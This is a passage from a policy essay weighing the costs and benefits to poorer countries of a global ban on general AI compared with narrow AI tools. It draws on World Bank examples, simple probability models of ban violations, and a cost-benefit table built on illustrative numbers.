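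The World Bank's enthusiasm for small AI is weaker support for a narrow-only path than it appears. Its report gives five examples in use. Nuru, a crop-disease tool, and Cough Against TB, which screens people by the sound of their cough, each do a single task offline on a phone. But PROMPTS, which answers Kenyan mothers' questions in Swahili, runs on a model adapted from Meta's Llama. Rori, a mathematics tutor, and Ask Viamo Anything, which answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, both use large models in the cloud.

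Rori has some of the best evidence of the five. In a randomised trial in Ghana, it raised mathematics scores by about a year's worth of learning, at a running cost of about $5 per pupil. A freeze would let Rori continue, but a return to narrow AI would probably end it, along with PROMPTS and Ask Viamo Anything.

Countries may also leapfrog with something other than AI. Mohamed Shareef, a former minister in the Maldives, argues in GovInsider's *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI* that countries without old identity and payment systems can build modern ones straight away. Rwanda did this with eKash, a national payment system. Ordinary software like this would be legal under any of the proposed bans.

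### Missing inputs make a ban cheaper

If Mousa is right, a ban on general AI would harm poor countries less than its critics fear. A clinic with no electricity can't use a language model now, so it would lose nothing from a ban. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that low-income countries account for less than one percent of ChatGPT use.

Middle-income countries have more to lose, because they accounted for half of ChatGPT's worldwide traffic within six months of its launch. Current use is also a poor guide to losses over the coming decades, because many clinics that have no electricity today will get it, and the ban would then affect them.

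Missing inputs also hold back narrow AI, but perhaps not as much. Nuru works on a phone without a signal, while a farmer who wants advice from a large model must at least be able to make a call.

Supporters of general AI can reasonably reply that some of the missing inputs are people, whose work general AI might do. The World Bank points out that poorer countries have too few doctors, agricultural experts, business specialists and skilled officials, and that training them can take generations. A system that could do most of their work might help a country plan its power lines, train its mechanics and run its clinics. Narrow AI can read X-rays, but that ability may not help with the next problem.

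In a trial of Google's software for diabetic eye disease, new problems appeared once clinics began using it. Poor lighting became an obstacle, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs. Slow internet made some uploads take more than a minute. Unlike the eye software, a general assistant could have suggested a way to work offline or a better lamp, though someone would still have had to buy the lamp.

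Even good advice often isn't enough on its own. Mousa cites an experiment that gave Indian textile firms free, hands-on management consulting. The consulting raised productivity by 17 percent, but slowly, and most firms had never adopted the same freely available practices on their own. She argues that people learn management mostly by doing it. In Kenya, an adviser based on GPT-4 made no clear difference to the average small business. Models have improved since that trial, so it can't rule out that general AI will one day replace a manager, but nobody has yet shown that it can in a poor country.

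Mousa adds that if AI no longer requires people working with it, it doesn't require local people, and the profits will go to its foreign owners. That is a serious worry about growth and jobs, but it matters less to a patient who gets a correct diagnosis. *AI and the future of development* suggests that cheap education, healthcare and energy could raise living standards in poor countries even without raising their output.

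Some of the hopeful examples don't require general AI. In the IMF's *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026), a woman far from the nearest oncologist photographs a tumour on her leg and gets a diagnosis. A narrow tool trained on suitable images could do this. General AI could add more by working out how to get her treated, but only if there were a hospital she could reach and afford.

### Interchangeable electricity, specialised AI

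Electricity from a solar panel runs a fan just as well as electricity from a coal plant, but narrow AI can replace general AI on a task only if somebody has built a narrow tool for that task.

Electricity is somewhat less interchangeable than this suggests. Solar power generated at noon can't light a room at night without storage, and 25 watts is too little to run an iron. Solar users fill these gaps with batteries and bigger panels, and a health service could fill its gaps with additional narrow AI tools. Such tools can be better than general ones at their own tasks. The World Bank cites a small model, trained to detect hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, that outperformed a much larger one.

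However, a battery can power any appliance within its capacity, while each additional narrow tool covers only one more task and needs its own data, developers and local trial. Building a tool is clearly worthwhile for a disease as common as tuberculosis, but nobody is likely to do it for hundreds of rarer complaints. Penda's decision trees also left rarer complaints uncovered.

The difference is therefore small for jobs that involve answering the same question repeatedly, such as screening X-rays, forecasting rain or scoring loans, but large for a nurse or teacher who can't predict what the next person will ask. The World Bank likewise finds that small models fall furthest behind on complex or open-ended tasks.

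### Mass production and the price of narrow AI

Solar panels became cheap as factories made the same product in enormous numbers and learned to make it for less. With narrow AI, making another copy costs almost nothing, and most of the expense is in building the tool and adapting it to a place:

- cost per user = cost of building the tool ÷ number of users + cost of running it for one user

Suppose a farming tool costs $2 million to build. That is about 5 cents each for 38 million farmers, but $20 each for a crop that only 100,000 people grow. Building one tool also does little to reduce the cost of the next if the next needs different data. Narrow AI could therefore be very cheap for large groups with the same problem and stay expensive for small ones.

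General-purpose models have become much cheaper, and this has helped small models. The World Bank reports that in 2022 the smallest model roughly as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024 the smallest had 3.8 billion, and the price of a given amount of output had fallen from about $20 to a few cents. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research behind such savings, along with work on more efficient chips.

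Many narrow tools don't need another large fall in price. They already run on phones, and their developers can take them to new countries without building a factory. The programme that sent monsoon forecasts to Indian farmers is expanding to 11 countries in 2026, according to The National's *What the India AI summit taught us* (2026). A ban on general AI could also push its engineers and investors into narrow AI, which might then improve faster.

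The argument about running costs is convincing, but new investment might not go where poorer countries need it. The World Bank warns that a tool for people on low incomes may never earn back its cost, even if it is cheap to run, because its users can't pay for the value it creates. It also observes that companies in rich countries tend to design products that save expensive labour, while poorer countries mainly lack skills.

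A solar panel designed for a German roof also works on a Pakistani one, but medical AI may not transfer so easily. In Nigeria, a tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests.

Public money could fill the gap, as it did when India's government provided a developer with chips to train a model in local languages. The ban's details would also matter, because chips could still get cheaper if it only capped the largest training runs.

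### Partial success and a single violator

Carbon damage grows with total emissions, so each tonne a country avoids helps a little, whatever other countries do. The danger from general AI depends more on whether anyone builds a system that people can't control, so one developer who ignored a ban could still cause a catastrophe even if all the others obeyed it.

Let n be the number of governments and companies able to break the ban, and p the chance that each does so within ten years. If they decide independently:

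- chance that nobody breaks the ban = (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten actors could violate the ban and each has a 5 percent chance of doing so, a figure invented for illustration, the ban holds with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

Partial success can still reduce the danger, much as a partial cut in emissions reduces climate damage. By the same formula, if chip controls reduced the number of possible violators from ten to five, the chance that the ban holds would rise to about 77 percent. A violation wouldn't be an immediate catastrophe, because someone working in secret with fewer chips would need longer, and others might find them in time. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a pause that left out some countries would provide more time.

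This makes the contrast with carbon much weaker for the United States and China than for most poorer countries, which are not among the possible violators. A Pakistani family with solar panels saves money even if every other country burns coal, but a poor country that gives up general-purpose models alone loses their benefits and avoids almost none of the danger. It could help in other ways, such as refusing to host a violator's data centre or letting inspectors trace chips, and could reasonably ask for something in return.

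### When narrow AI alone would be worth it

Whether a poorer country gains from a worldwide return to narrow AI depends on the benefit it gives up, the danger it avoids and any payment it receives. In an example with invented numbers, a country has 50 million people and an average income of $1,500 a year.

- **Benefit forgone.** With general AI allowed, all AI together would be worth $60 per person each year. Narrow AI alone would be worth $20, so the ban costs $40.
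- **Danger avoided.** A catastrophe would cost each person 40 years of income, or $60,000. The ban lowers the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points a year, which is worth 0.001 × $60,000 = $60.
- **Payment.** At first, the country receives nothing.

The net gain is the danger avoided, plus the payment, minus the benefit given up. Here that is $60 + $0 − $40 = $20 per person each year, so the ban is worthwhile. The next table uses different assumptions.

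| Assumption | Benefit forgone | Cut in yearly risk | Value of danger avoided | Payment | Net gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $40 | 0.1 points | $60 | $0 | +$20 |
| Missing inputs halve what the country loses | $20 | 0.1 points | $60 | $0 | +$40 |
| Richer countries pay $10 per person | $40 | 0.1 points | $60 | $10 | +$30 |
| The ban cuts the risk by a tenth as much | $40 | 0.01 points | $6 | $0 | −$34 |
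| The same weaker ban, with a payment | $40 | 0.01 points | $6 | $10 | −$24 |
| General AI would supply scarce professionals | $300 | 0.1 points | $60 | $0 | −$240 |
| The same, but the ban also removes more danger | $300 | 0.5 points | $300 | $0 | $0 |

The answer usually depends most on the cut in risk, because it is by far the least certain number. In the starting case, the country breaks even if the ban removes 40 ÷ 60,000, or about 0.067 percentage points of risk a year, which is about 1.3 points over twenty years. If all of the roughly 10 percent extinction risk that Scher and colleagues cite from experts fell within those twenty years, the ban would have to remove only about an eighth of it to break even. If the risk were a thousand times smaller, even a ban that removed all of it would be worth only about 30 cents per person each year.

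Valuing a catastrophe only by lost income leaves out most of what people value about being alive, and everyone not yet born. However, a government with patients dying now may care less about a loss decades away.

Low income doesn't by itself change the result, because the benefit and the loss both shrink with it. The result depends on the share of income that general AI would add. If general AI could do the work of missing doctors, engineers and managers, that share might be very large. With $300 at stake, the ban would have to lower the risk by nearly 10 percentage points over twenty years, which is about the whole risk the experts estimate. But an AI system that could do all those jobs would also be closer to what supporters of a ban fear, so the benefit and the danger would probably rise together.

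The governments that would have to make this choice have so far paid little attention to the danger. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 official statements on AI from ten African governments and the African Union, as well as national strategies. They found hopes for development throughout, but very little on long-term risks such as the concentration of power or increasingly capable AI. In the foreword to the *World Development Report*, the World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, advises developing countries to let the rich world worry about whether AI will doom humanity. This advice gives no weight to avoiding the danger, which is reasonable if the danger is negligible or if these countries can't affect it, but human extinction would kill their people too.

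For a single country, the payment can matter more than the risk. If the ban will go ahead whether or not the country joins, joining doesn't change its protection. In the starting case, joining would then be worthwhile only if the payment, or the penalty for staying out, exceeded $40 per person. Poorer countries negotiating as a group could affect whether the ban works, so the reduction in risk would matter to their decision.

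Paying $10 a year to each of the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries would cost $68 billion. According to Mousa, the largest cloud companies may invest about ten times that much, $690 billion, in AI in a single year. Richer countries could afford the payments, but in the example they would not make up for a ban that barely reduced the danger.

A freeze might suit the country better than a return to narrow AI. If keeping existing general-purpose models preserved $50 of the $60 benefit, the freeze would cost $10 per person instead of $40. With the same cut in risk, the net gain would be $50. Giving up the existing models as well would cost another $30 each year, which would be worthwhile only if those models added at least 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk, or if a ban that left them in use would be much easier to break.
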